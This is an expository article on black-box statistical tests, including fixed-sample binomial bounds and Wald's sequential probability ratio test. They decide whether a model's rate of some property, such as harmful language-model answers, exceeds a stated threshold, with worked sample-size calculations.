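# Black-box statistical tests of whether a model property exceeds a threshold

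## What is being decided, and what one query reveals

A black-box threshold test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model shows some behaviour more often than a stated limit, using only the inputs the tester sends and the outputs the model returns. The methods come from industrial quality control, where inspectors judge a batch of goods from a sample. Researchers have since applied them to software, image classifiers and language models.

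Suppose a company wants to use a language model on its customer-service page and will tolerate harmful answers to at most 1 in 1,000 requests. The supplier provides only an interface for querying the model. The company can send as many requests as its budget allows, but it must eventually accept or reject the model.

The company must first define what it is counting. The *property* is a yes-or-no test applied to one output, here "this answer is harmful", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The *judge* is the person, program or second model that applies that test. The *input distribution* is the probability distribution that the test requests are drawn from, for instance by picking at random from last month's customer messages. Together with the model, these determine the *true rate* p, the probability that the property is 1 on an input from that distribution. The *threshold* θ is the rate that the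 tester compares p with, here 0.001. A *query* consists of sending the model one input and scoring its output, and testing effort is measured in queries.

So p depends on the judge as well as the model, and the judge's effect can be large. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five ways of scoring answers to the same prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. The benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four marked between about 12% and about 45% unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that testers can change the measured harm rate without changing the model, by changing the scoring rule or the way they elicit answers.

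### One query

A query yields a single 0 or 1. If the tester draws inputs independently, and neither model nor judge changes along the way, the results behave like tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with unknown probability p. Statisticians call these Bernoulli trials. The chance of seeing exactly k ones in n queries is

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) counts the ways to place k ones among n results. The order of the results carries no information about p, so the tester needs to keep only the two numbers n and k.

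The randomness in this coin can come from the inputs or from the model. A deterministic image classifier always gives the same picture the same label, so the randomness comes only from how the pictures are drawn. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) instead holds one prompt fixed. The randomness then comes from the model, which samples its words, and p is the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but a low rate on one prompt is a different finding from a low rate over all customer requests.

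One query usually reveals little about a rare failure. Suppose the company wants to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000. A harmless answer has probability 0.999 under the lower rate and 0.998 under the higher one, so it barely helps to distinguish them. A harmful answer is twice as likely under the higher rate, but even at that rate the tester needs 500 queries on average to see one. Long runs without a failure are also weaker evidence than they seem. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether compilers alter a model's predictions, gives the example of a 1% failure rate, at which 100 independent draws contain no failure about 37% of the time. The probability is also about 37% for 1,000 draws at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

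### The decision problem

Ideally a test would pass every model with p ≤ θ and fail every other. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the testing tool PROVERO, regard that as intractable and loosen it with two numbers that the user chooses, a margin η and an error probability δ. Their requirement is:

- if p ≤ θ, the test returns "pass" with probability at least 1 − δ;
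- if p > θ + η, the test returns "fail" with probability at least 1 − δ.

Either verdict is acceptable when the true rate p is between θ and θ + η. With θ = 0.001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a model with p = 0.0008 passes with probability at least 99%, a model with p = 0.003 fails with probability at least 99%, and a model with p = 0.0015 may pass or fail. A *false pass* is a pass when p exceeds θ + η, and a *false fail* is a fail when p is at or below θ. Users who are more concerned about one error than the other can set separate limits on the two error probabilities, usually written α and β.

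The margin is needed because sampling cannot reliably distinguish rates that are nearly equal. If one model has a failure rate of exactly 0.001 and another has a rate of 0.001001, 10,000 queries produce an average of 10 failures from the first and 10.01 from the second. Under any rule for judging those results, the two models' chances of passing differ by at most one percentage point, so no rule can pass the first 99% of the time and fail the second 99% of the time. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, use the older name "indifference region" for the range in which the user declares in advance that both answers are equally acceptable. They centre the region on the threshold, whereas Baluta and colleagues put it just above the threshold.

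A pass is therefore evidence only against rates above θ + η. A company that cannot tolerate more than 1 failure in 1,000 should set θ + η to 0.001, for example with θ and η both at 0.0005, and accept the extra queries this requires.

Li and colleagues set a stricter requirement. They count either verdict as an error when p is inside the margin, and they add a third outcome, "inconclusive". A pass then means p ≤ θ, with no slack, and the chance of issuing one wrongly is at most δ. However, their requirement limits wrong verdicts without requiring any correct ones, so a procedure that always returned "inconclusive" would satisfy it. Baluta and colleagues rule this out by requiring the correct verdict with probability 1 − δ when p is outside the margin.

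### Two cases

Two settings from the PROVERO paper serve as standard tasks for comparing procedures. Case A is the paper's worked example. Case B takes its threshold, margin and error probability from the paper's experiments on small handwritten-digit classifiers, with a true rate at or near zero.

| | θ | η | δ | True rate p | Pass required if | Fail required if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.3 | p ≤ 0.1 | p > 0.101 |
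| Case B | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | at or near 0 | p ≤ 0.0001 | p > 0.0011 |

In Case A, the answer becomes clear early. About 30 of the first 100 queries return 1, whereas a rate of 0.1 would give about 10. The difficulty is stopping early while keeping the guarantee.

In Case B, the tester sees long runs of zeros. A hundred queries with no failures would occur 90% of the time even if the true rate were 0.0011, so that result doesn't settle whether the rate exceeds the threshold. Because the margin is ten times the threshold, the test can also pass a model that fails on 1 input in 1,000, ten times the stated limit, without violating its guarantee.

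### What a verdict means

The error probability δ bounds how often the test would err over many runs, not the probability that a particular verdict is wrong. Li and colleagues warn that their bounds are "not posterior probabilities of individual verdicts". Suppose a test with δ = 0.01 is applied to 1,000 models, of which 990 are bad, with rates above θ + η, and 10 are good, with rates below θ. The test may pass about 10 of the bad models by mistake, and it will pass about 10 of the good ones. About half of all passes would then be wrong, even though the test has at most a 1% chance of erring on any given model.

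To calculate the probability that a particular verdict is right, the tester needs a prior belief. Kaur multiplies the prior odds of "elevated risk" against "acceptable risk" by how much likelier the result is under the first hypothesis than under the second. For 520 prompts with no harmful answers, and hypothesized rates of 0.001 for elevated risk and 0.0005 for acceptable risk, that factor is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would then give the higher one a probability of about 44%. A threshold test with a guaranteed δ needs no prior belief, which is much of its appeal, but it doesn't give the probability that its verdict is right, as many readers think it does.

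A test only has to determine which side of the threshold p falls on, so it can stop as soon as that is clear, whereas an estimate of p has to be accurate wherever p lies. Baluta and colleagues compare the two for Case A. Estimating p to within half the margin takes over 55 million queries by the standard bound they use, while PROVERO returns "fail" after 4,246. At 70.9 milliseconds per query, their figure for a large image classifier, that is more than 1,083 hours of computing against about five minutes. The 55 million figure comes from a loose bound, but tighter ones still require millions of queries. The tester gives up precision, because the "fail" in Case A comes with no guarantee about whether p is 0.2 or 0.4.

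### Sampling and proof

Formal verification usually checks whether any input violates the specification. A verifier translates the network into a set of constraints, and a solver searches for such an input. This requires access to the network's internals, so a customer who can only query the network cannot do it. Baluta and colleagues add that solvers slow down severely on non-linear constraints and that the methods they surveyed handle only deterministic networks.

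An intermediate approach is to count the failing inputs instead of looking for one. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) did this with guaranteed precision in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, but their tool, NPAQ, still has to encode the whole network as a logical formula. It handled networks of around 50,000 parameters, all with weights of +1 or −1.

Sampling escapes these limits because it treats the model as a source of zeros and ones, whatever its size, but it can never show that p is exactly zero. One objection is that this is too weak for security, since an attacker needs only one failing input and will search for it, however rare such inputs are. The PROVERO paper replies that the share of failing inputs matters in its own right for some defences. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies an image by a majority vote over many randomly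 disturbed copies, so its answer depends on how many copies the network gets wrong, not on how near the closest bad one lies. The objection still holds for a plain model facing a determined attacker, and passing the test there only describes how the model behaves on ordinary traffic.

Nazeri and colleagues observe that a language model that samples its words seldom gives harmful output a probability of exactly zero, even after safety training, so it is often more useful to ask how small that probability is than whether harmful output is possible. They also judge that existing formal methods can't readily be applied to such models, because the inputs and outputs are so large and the generation is random.

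### The assumptions

The first requirement is that each input be drawn independently from the same distribution. Li and colleagues count random draws with replacement from a fixed dataset as meeting this requirement. A hundred paraphrases of one request would not meet it.

The model must also keep no memory between queries. Baluta and colleagues take this to mean that the model's response to one input does not use its outputs on earlier ones, and Li and colleagues also exclude any influence from other inputs processed in the same batch. A tester using a commercial interface may be unable to check these conditions. *GenOS* (2026), a paper on certificates for code generation, calls for a frozen model version and fixed settings during repeated calls. If the provider changes versions or reuses stored results in a way that links one call to another, the tester has to separate the runs or use methods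 that allow for dependence.

The coin-toss mathematics rests on those two conditions. A correct judge matters for a different reason: without one, the theorems still hold, but for the rate at which the judge says "harmful" and not for the rate of harm. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the conversion. If the judge flags a share TPR of the truly bad outputs and a share FPR of the good ones, a true rate of θ appears as

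FPR + (TPR − FPR) · θ

A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones turns a true rate of 0.001 into an apparent rate of about 0.011. A tester who compared this apparent rate with the original threshold would fail even a model that never gives harmful answers.

Finally, the test inputs have to follow the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Kaur lists this among the minimum requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from test results. More queries cannot correct a mismatch, because they only give a more precise estimate of the rate on the wrong inputs.

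### Where the methods come from

In 1929 Dodge and Romig proposed inspecting manufactured goods in two steps, with a small sample to settle the clear cases and a larger one for borderline batches. Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, trace the next advance to Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy, who wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending a trial of anti-aircraft guns early. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a wartime research group at Columbia University, responded in 1943 with a test that evaluates the evidence after every observation. The authorities kept it secret for a time, and Wald published the theory at the end of the war in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). By then thousands of production facilities had used it for quality control, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

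Computer scientists adopted acceptance sampling from factory inspection to check software and other systems that involve chance. They ran a simulation many times and tested whether the share of runs with some property reached a threshold. Legay, Lukina and colleagues date the field to 2002 in *Statistical model checking* (2019). Younes and Simmons made an early proposal in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Work on neural networks followed, with NPAQ in 2019 and PROVERO in 2020. For language models, Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 application of classical hypothesis tests to factual accuracy. They themselves test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit set by the user.

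## Proofs for tests with a fixed number of queries

In the simplest threshold test, the tester chooses a number of queries N and a cut-off c in advance, runs the model on N inputs drawn from the input distribution, and counts how many outputs have the property. The model passes if this count K is at most c and fails otherwise. Statisticians call this a *fixed-sample test* because the number of queries doesn't depend on the results.

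To meet the requirement of Baluta and colleagues, N and c must satisfy two inequalities:

- at p = θ, the chance that K exceeds c is at most δ (false fails);
- at p = θ + η, the chance that K is c or less is at most δ (false passes).

Only these two rates need checking, because a higher p makes high counts more likely. Among acceptable models, the risk of a false fail is therefore greatest for one exactly at θ, and among unacceptable models, the risk of a false pass is greatest for one just above θ + η. The proofs below all bound these same two probabilities, but a looser bound requires more queries. The loosest proof requires 28 times as many queries as the tightest in Case A, and more than 5,000 times as many in Case B.

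### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits how far the observed share K/N is likely to stray from the true rate. For any t > 0,

P(K/N ≥ p + t) ≤ exp(−2Nt²)

and the same limit holds for a share that falls short of p by t or more. Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, sets out the proof, which is short. Take any s > 0. The share K/N reaches p + t exactly when exp(s(K − Np)) reaches exp(sNt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given value with probability at most its average divided by that value. Because the queries are independent, the average of exp(s(K − Np)) is the average for a single query raised to the power N, and for a single 0-or-1 result that average is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(N(s²/8 − st)). Choosing s = 4t makes this as small as possible and gives exp(−2Nt²).

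To turn the inequality into a test, put the cut-off halfway across the margin, at a share of θ + η/2. A wrong verdict now requires the observed share to be off by at least η/2, which has probability at most exp(−Nη²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

N = 2 ln(1/δ) / η²

For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 9.2 million queries. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives the version for estimating p, which has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) and would require 10.6 million. A threshold test doesn't need the factor of 2 because only one of its two verdicts can be wrong for any given model, while an estimate can be too high or too low.

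Baluta and colleagues calculate their baseline of 55 million queries from N = 12 ln(1/δ)/η². They derive this formula from a Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, in which the chance that the observed rate exceeds the true rate p by at least t is at most exp(−Nt²/(3p)). They set t = η/2 and p = 1, its largest possible value. But a tester who wants to avoid false fails only needs the bound to hold for true rates up to θ. With p = 0.1, Case A needs 5.5 million queries.

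That substitution isn't always safe. Baluta and colleagues state the bound for every deviation between 0 and 1, but Gerbessiotis proves it only for deviations no larger than p. For larger deviations, the bound can be badly wrong. At a rate of 0.0001, 10,000 queries produce one event on average. The formula gives a probability of about 2 in a trillion for ten or more events, while the true probability is about 1 in 9 million. In Case B, half the margin is five times the threshold, so the proof doesn't cover the formula with θ plugged in. The 55 million baseline still holds, because Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the same verdicts with a sixth of the queries.

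### Exact binomial tails

There is no need to bound the two error probabilities when a computer can add them up. The chance of c or fewer events is the binomial formula given earlier, summed over every count from 0 to c. The tester starts at c = 0, finds the smallest N that keeps false passes within δ, checks the false fails at that N, and moves to the next c if there are too many. For Case B the search goes like this:

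| Events allowed (c) | Queries needed to hold false passes to 1% | False fails at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,185 | 34% |
| 1 | about 6,030 | 12% |
| 2 | about 7,640 | 4.2% |
| 3 | about 9,130 | 1.4% |
| 4 | about 10,550 | 0.5% |

The first row that meets both limits has a cut-off of 4 and about 10,550 queries. A model with no failures always passes this test, and a model that fails on 1 input in 2,000, which is inside the margin, passes about 39% of the time.

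In Case A the same calculation gives about 1.96 million queries and a cut-off near 196,700 events. The methods compare as follows, with the third row using the strongest bound in Gerbessiotis's survey, exp(−N·D), where D = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) measures how far the cut-off share r lies from the rate p:

| Method | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 12 ln(1/δ)/η² | 55 million | 55 million |
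| Hoeffding, 2 ln(1/δ)/η² | 9.2 million | 9.2 million |
| Chernoff bound with D, best cut-off | 3.3 million | about 16,500 |
| Exact binomial | 1.96 million | about 10,550 |

Hoeffding's figure is the same in both cases because θ doesn't appear in the formula. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the inequality uses only the range of the outcomes, here 0 to 1, and is loose when they vary little. The variance of a single 0-or-1 result is p(1 − p). Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25, but the variance is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.0011 at p = 0.0011. Using the actual variance reduces Case A from 9.2 million queries to 3.3 million. The remaining saving comes from the shape of the tail. An exponential bound puts the 1% point about 3.03 standard deviations from the mean, but in samples this large it is at about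 2.33. The number of queries grows with the square of that distance.

Exact sample sizes are harder to find for estimation than for a threshold test, because the guarantee must hold at infinitely many values of p. *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters* (Chen, 2007) proves that the worst case always lies among a finite set of values, which makes the computation manageable. For a threshold test, only the two endpoints need checking, so a short program can find the exact sample size.

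Many testers use the bell curve instead. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing AI for driverless trains, gives the standard formula

N ≥ (z₁√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z₂√(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate that should pass, p₂ is the rate that should fail, and z₁ and z₂ are the bell-curve distances for the two error limits (2.33 for 1%). In Case A, where the test expects nearly 200,000 events, the formula is accurate and again gives 1.96 million. In Case B it gives 10,075, which is slightly too few. With a cut-off of 3 the test would wrongly fail a model at the threshold 1.9% of the time, and with a cut-off of 4 it would wrongly pass a model at 0.0011 about 1.4% of the time. The discrepancy is small, but a tester who has promised 1% has broken the promise either way.

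The approximation fails completely when the tester observes no events. Wiesbrock also gives a bell-curve interval for the failure rate, the observed share plus or minus z times the square root of (share/N). If the observed share is zero, this interval has zero width however few queries the tester has made. Wiesbrock intends it for large samples, but even several thousand queries may be too few for a rare property.

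### Clopper–Pearson bounds

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson used the same binomial tails to find which rates an observed count rules out. After k events in N queries, the upper bound u is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have probability exactly δ. A count that low would be even less likely at any higher rate.

The upper bound u falls below the true rate p with probability at most δ, for every N and every p. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the matching statement for the lower bound, and the argument for u is symmetric. The bound u is below p only when the probability of k or fewer events, computed at p, is less than δ. Let k* be the largest count for which this holds. Then the bound is wrong exactly when the tester sees k* or fewer events, which happens with probability below δ. This probability is usually somewhat below δ because the event count is a whole number,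 so its cumulative probabilities seldom equal δ exactly.

The threshold test passes the model if u is at most θ + η. This is the same rule as the cut-off c, since u is at most θ + η exactly when k events or fewer would have probability at most δ if the true rate were θ + η. In Case B, 4 events in 10,550 queries give an upper bound at 99% confidence of just under 0.0011, so the model passes. With 5 events the upper bound is about 0.00124, so the model fails. The lower bound, computed from the other tail, is then about 0.00012, which is above θ, so the count also supports failing the model. The upper bound is more informative than pass or fail alone, because a reader with a stricter limit can compare the bound with that limit.

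*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the interval from Hoeffding's inequality. If the true rate equals Hoeffding's upper endpoint, a count at or below the observed one has at most the permitted probability. The Clopper–Pearson upper endpoint is the rate at which that probability exactly equals the permitted value, so it can't be higher than Hoeffding's.

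Nazeri and colleagues computed these intervals at 99% confidence for one prompt at two settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound was zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the bounds jumped whenever one appeared. Their intervals are two-sided and allow half the error probability on each side. A tester who only needs an upper bound can assign all the error probability to that side. If no harmful answers appear, it then takes 299 queries instead of 368 to show at 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%.

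### Demanding a clean sheet

Those 299 queries come from the simplest cut-off, c = 0, under which a single event fails the model. Testers who use this rule usually name one limit L and no margin, so L plays the part of θ + η. A model with rate p gets through N queries without an event with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To hold false passes to δ the tester needs (1 − L)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − L)

At 95% confidence, showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 queries without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The largest of the eight safety benchmarks Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, too few for the 0.1% limit. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that may overlook a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

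For small L, ln(1 − L) is close to −L, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the formula simplifies to N ≈ 3/L. Conversely, if N queries produce no event, the rate is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58%, and the exact bound is 0.57%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

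The rule needs few queries because it does not guarantee that a good model will probably pass. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit of 1%. The chance of 299 clean queries is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so the test fails this model nearly four times out of five. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the requirement to 459 clean queries, and the same model then passes only 10% of the time. In general, a model at half the limit passes with probability close to the square root of δ. To pass the 299-query test 95% of the time, a model needs a rate of about 1 in 5,800, which is about 1/58 of the limit.

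The remedy is to allow some events and make more queries. Each row below holds false passes to 5% for a limit of 1%:

| Events allowed | Queries | Chance that a model at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |
| 22 | about 3,140 | 95% |

For the test to be as likely to pass this model, whose true rate is near half the limit, as to fail a model at the limit, it needs about ten and a half times as many queries as the clean-sheet test. Wiesbrock applies his formula to this case and gets about 3,130. For a limit of 0.1%, the figures are ten times larger, about 31,400 queries against 2,995. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on who is harmed by a false fail. A regulator might accept the clean-sheet test and leave suppliers to build models well below the limit, but a company using it to choose between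 two usable models would be rejecting good ones.

### Looking more than once

Every guarantee so far assumes that the tester reads the count once, after N queries. It is tempting to look earlier and stop if the result is already good. Take the first four rows of the table. Each is a valid test with at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is 1%. Now suppose the tester makes 299 queries and passes the model if there are no events. If there are some, the tester carries on to 473 and passes it on one event, then to 628 and two, then to 773 and three. A model at exactly 1% has these chances of having passed by each look:

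| Looks taken | Queries so far | Chance that the model has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 473 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 628 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 773 | 10.7% |

If a model passes at an early look at the data, that pass still counts, and each extra look gives a bad model another chance to pass. If the number of looks is unlimited, a model exactly at the threshold eventually passes with probability 1.

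Medical statisticians met the problem in drug trials. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 34 had fixed the number of patients in advance, yet 33 analysed the results along the way. He tabulated how often repeated tests at the 5% level find a difference between two equally good treatments: 19% of the time with 10 tests, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. The same problem affects leaderboards for AI models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

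A tester can sometimes stop early without changing any error probability. In Case B, the tester can stop at the fifth event, because no later result can bring the count back down to 4 and change the verdict. Stopping early has limited benefit in Case A, where the tester still needs about 656,000 queries to exceed the cut-off of 196,700 if the model's true rate is 0.3.

A tester who wants the option of stopping early if results are promising can set a stricter level for each look at the data. Pocock calculated that ten looks at about the 1% level give an overall error of 5%. A cruder correction, which works for any test, divides δ by the number of looks. With four looks, each uses a 1.25% level, and the number of failure-free queries needed to pass at the first look rises from 299 to 437. Both corrections require the tester to fix the maximum number of looks before starting.

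## Proofs for tests that stop early: the sequential probability ratio test

A fixed-sample test keeps its error rate only if the tester checks the results once. Wald designed the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) for repeated checks. It measures the evidence after each query and stops once the evidence is strong enough for either hypothesis. In Case A, it takes about 2,080 queries on average, against 1.96 million for the exact fixed-sample test.

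### The procedure

The tester picks two rates to compare, here p₀ = θ and p₁ = θ + η. After each query the tester computes the *likelihood ratio* Λ, which is the probability of the results so far if the true rate were p₁, divided by their probability if it were p₀. After n queries with k ones,

Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With α as the limit on false fails and β as the limit on false passes, the rule is:

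- if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α, stop and fail the model;
- if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α), stop and pass it;
- otherwise, make another query.

When both limits are 1%, the bounds are 99 and 1/99. The test is easier to follow in logarithms, where the running total starts at 0 and the test stops when the total reaches +4.595 or −4.595. In Case A, each 1 adds 0.00995 to the total and each 0 subtracts 0.00111. In Case B, each 1 adds 2.40 and each 0 subtracts 0.0010.

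Since only n and k matter, the tester can work out the stopping points in advance. For Case B they are:

| Events so far | Pass at query | Fail if the latest event comes by query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,593 | – |
| 1 | 6,990 | – |
| 2 | 9,388 | 202 |
| 3 | 11,785 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 14,183 | 4,997 |

A model with no events passes after 4,593 queries, about 400 more than in the clean-sheet test. But the SPRT lets the tester continue after an event, with each event delaying the pass by about 2,400 queries, and the chance of failing a model exactly at the threshold drops from 34% to about 0.4%.

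### Why the bounds control the errors

Call the upper bound A and the lower bound B. Take any sequence of results that ends in a fail. Λ is then at least A, so the sequence is at least A times as probable at p₁ as at p₀. Adding up all such sequences, a fail is at least A times as probable at p₁ as at p₀. Let α′ be the actual chance of a false fail at p₀ and β′ the actual chance of a false pass at p₁. A model at p₁ fails with probability 1 − β′, so

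α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A

and the same argument applied to passes gives

β′ ≤ B(1 − α′)

The argument holds for sequences of any length, so looking after every query does no harm.

Wald obtained his bounds by treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for A and B. That would be exact if Λ always landed on a bound, but it usually jumps a little past, which statisticians call *overshoot*. Putting Wald's values of A and B back into the inequalities shows what they do guarantee:

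- α′ ≤ α/(1 − β) and β′ ≤ β/(1 − α);
- α′ + β′ ≤ α + β.

At most one of the two error rates can therefore exceed its limit, and when both limits are 1% the excess is at most about 0.01 percentage points. One rate does exceed its limit in Case B. A single event moves the total by more than half the distance to the upper bound, so fails overshoot a lot and the false-fail rate is only about 0.44%. Passes hardly overshoot, and the false-pass rate is about 1.005%, slightly above the 1% limit.

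Error rates can exceed their limits by more when the limits are loose. In an example, Legay and Delahaye compare rates of 0.5 and 0.3 with error limits of 20% and 10%. Wald's bounds guarantee only that the error rates are at most 22.2% and 12.5%, although the rates in 10,000 simulated runs were 17.5% and 8.2%.

Setting A = 1/α and B = β removes the excess, since the two inequalities then give α′ ≤ α and β′ ≤ β. In Case B this lengthens a clean run from 4,593 queries to 4,603. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that software packages still tend to use the approximate bounds. Evidence beyond the bound has no effect on the verdict, so overshoot wastes it. Their method recovers some of this evidence by multiplying the ratio at each step by the largest factor that keeps the error proof valid. The test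 never stops later than the one with the safe bounds, and in their simulations with bell-curve data it needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate version.

So far the proof covers only models whose rate is exactly p₀ or p₁. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, explain that it is enough to test the two rates that are hardest to tell apart, provided the true rate lies outside the margin. Suppose two models run side by side, the second with a higher rate, so that whenever the first returns a 1, the second does too. The second model's total is then never below the first's, so if the first model fails, the second must have failed by then as well. The chance of a fail therefore rises with p, so false fails are most likely at θ and false passes just above θ + η, as in a fixed-sample test.

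### The expected number of queries

On average, one query changes the logarithm of Λ by

d(p) = p · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Wald proved that the average total at stopping equals the average number of queries multiplied by d(p). Ignoring overshoot, the total at stopping is either ln A or ln B, so

expected queries ≈ (P(fail) · ln A + P(pass) · ln B) / d(p)

In Case A, with p = 0.3, the average change is 0.002207 per query and almost every run ends in a fail. Dividing 4.595 by 0.002207 gives about 2,080 queries, and most runs finish within about 200 of that. At p = θ, the average change is −0.0000055 per query. The average total at stopping is −4.50, because one run in a hundred ends at the wrong bound, so the expected number of queries is about 815,000.

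Near p = 0.1005, about halfway across the margin, the average change is zero and the total reaches a bound only through random fluctuation. The formula becomes 0/0 there, so we use a companion result that the average squared total at stopping equals the expected number of queries times the variance of one change. The expected number of queries is then (4.595)² / 0.00001106, or about 1.91 million.

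| Case | True rate | Expected queries | Exact fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2,080 | 1.96 million |
| A | 0.1 (θ) | 815,000 | 1.96 million |
| A | 0.1005 | 1.91 million | 1.96 million |
| A | 0.101 (θ + η) | 813,000 | 1.96 million |
| B | 0 | 4,593 | 10,550 |
| B | 0.0001 (θ) | 5,980 | 10,550 |
| B | 0.0004 | 10,500 | 10,550 |
| B | 0.0011 (θ + η) | 3,350 | 10,550 |

The Case B figures allow for overshoot, which matters more in that case. Ignoring it would lower the estimated worst case in the margin from about 10,500 queries to 8,800.

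At an error limit of 1%, the SPRT's worst-case average number of queries is just below the number the fixed-sample test needs. At stricter limits the SPRT's worst-case average is the higher of the two, because it grows with the square of ln(1/δ), while the fixed sample grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ). In Case A, lowering δ to 0.1% raises the SPRT's worst-case average to 4.3 million queries and the fixed sample to only 3.5 million.

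### Optimality at two rates

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the SPRT minimises the expected number of queries at both of the rates it compares, p₀ and p₁, among all tests whose chances of a false fail at p₀ and a false pass at p₁ are no higher than its own. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) outlines one proof, which shows that the SPRT minimises a suitably weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the expected numbers of queries at p₀ and p₁.

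The theorem compares tests at the SPRT's actual error rates. With Wald's approximate bounds, those rates usually differ from the limits the tester set, and Fischer and Ramdas note that the SPRT is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal for those limits. In Case B, for example, the SPRT's false-fail rate is less than half the permitted rate, so a test with a rate at the limit might need fewer samples on average.

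A second restriction, which matters more for testing models, is that the SPRT is optimal only at the two chosen rates, whereas users usually care about other rates too (Anderson, *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, 1960). In Case A, the SPRT is tuned to distinguish 0.1 from 0.101, so a single 1 is very weak evidence, and the test would need 462 queries to reject even a model that failed on every input. An SPRT that compared 0.1 with 0.3 would reject the Case A model after a little over 30 queries, about one-sixtieth as many as the original SPRT needs for that model, with the same limit on false fails. The tester can't simply switch to it, because a pass would then carry no guarantee against rates between 0.101 and 0.3.

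Between the two rates the difficulty is the opposite one: the evidence is balanced and the test keeps going. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) warns that the expected sample size can then significantly exceed that of a fixed-sample test with the same error probabilities. Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked in 1957 for the test with the smallest worst-case average instead. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, computed such tests for yes-or-no data. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 with 1% errors, they compare three designs at the rate where their optimal test is slowest, about 0.142:

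| Test | Average queries | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 259 | 1,007 | none |
| Fixed sample | 272 | 272 | 272 |
| Kiefer–Weiss | 199 | 364 | 480 |

The Kiefer–Weiss test still saves queries at the two design rates, where Novikov and colleagues found it about 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as a fixed sample when the two error limits are similar. Its stopping bounds move closer together as queries accumulate, so weaker evidence is enough to stop it late in a run. According to *Fading Boundaries* (2020), practitioners often go back to the SPRT or a fixed sample because the Kiefer–Weiss test is more complex to design and run. The statistician Gary Lorden, whose work is reviewed in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), proposed a simpler alternative called the "2-SPRT". It compares an intermediate rate with each of the two design rates and stops when the data rule out either design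 rate.

### Termination and truncation

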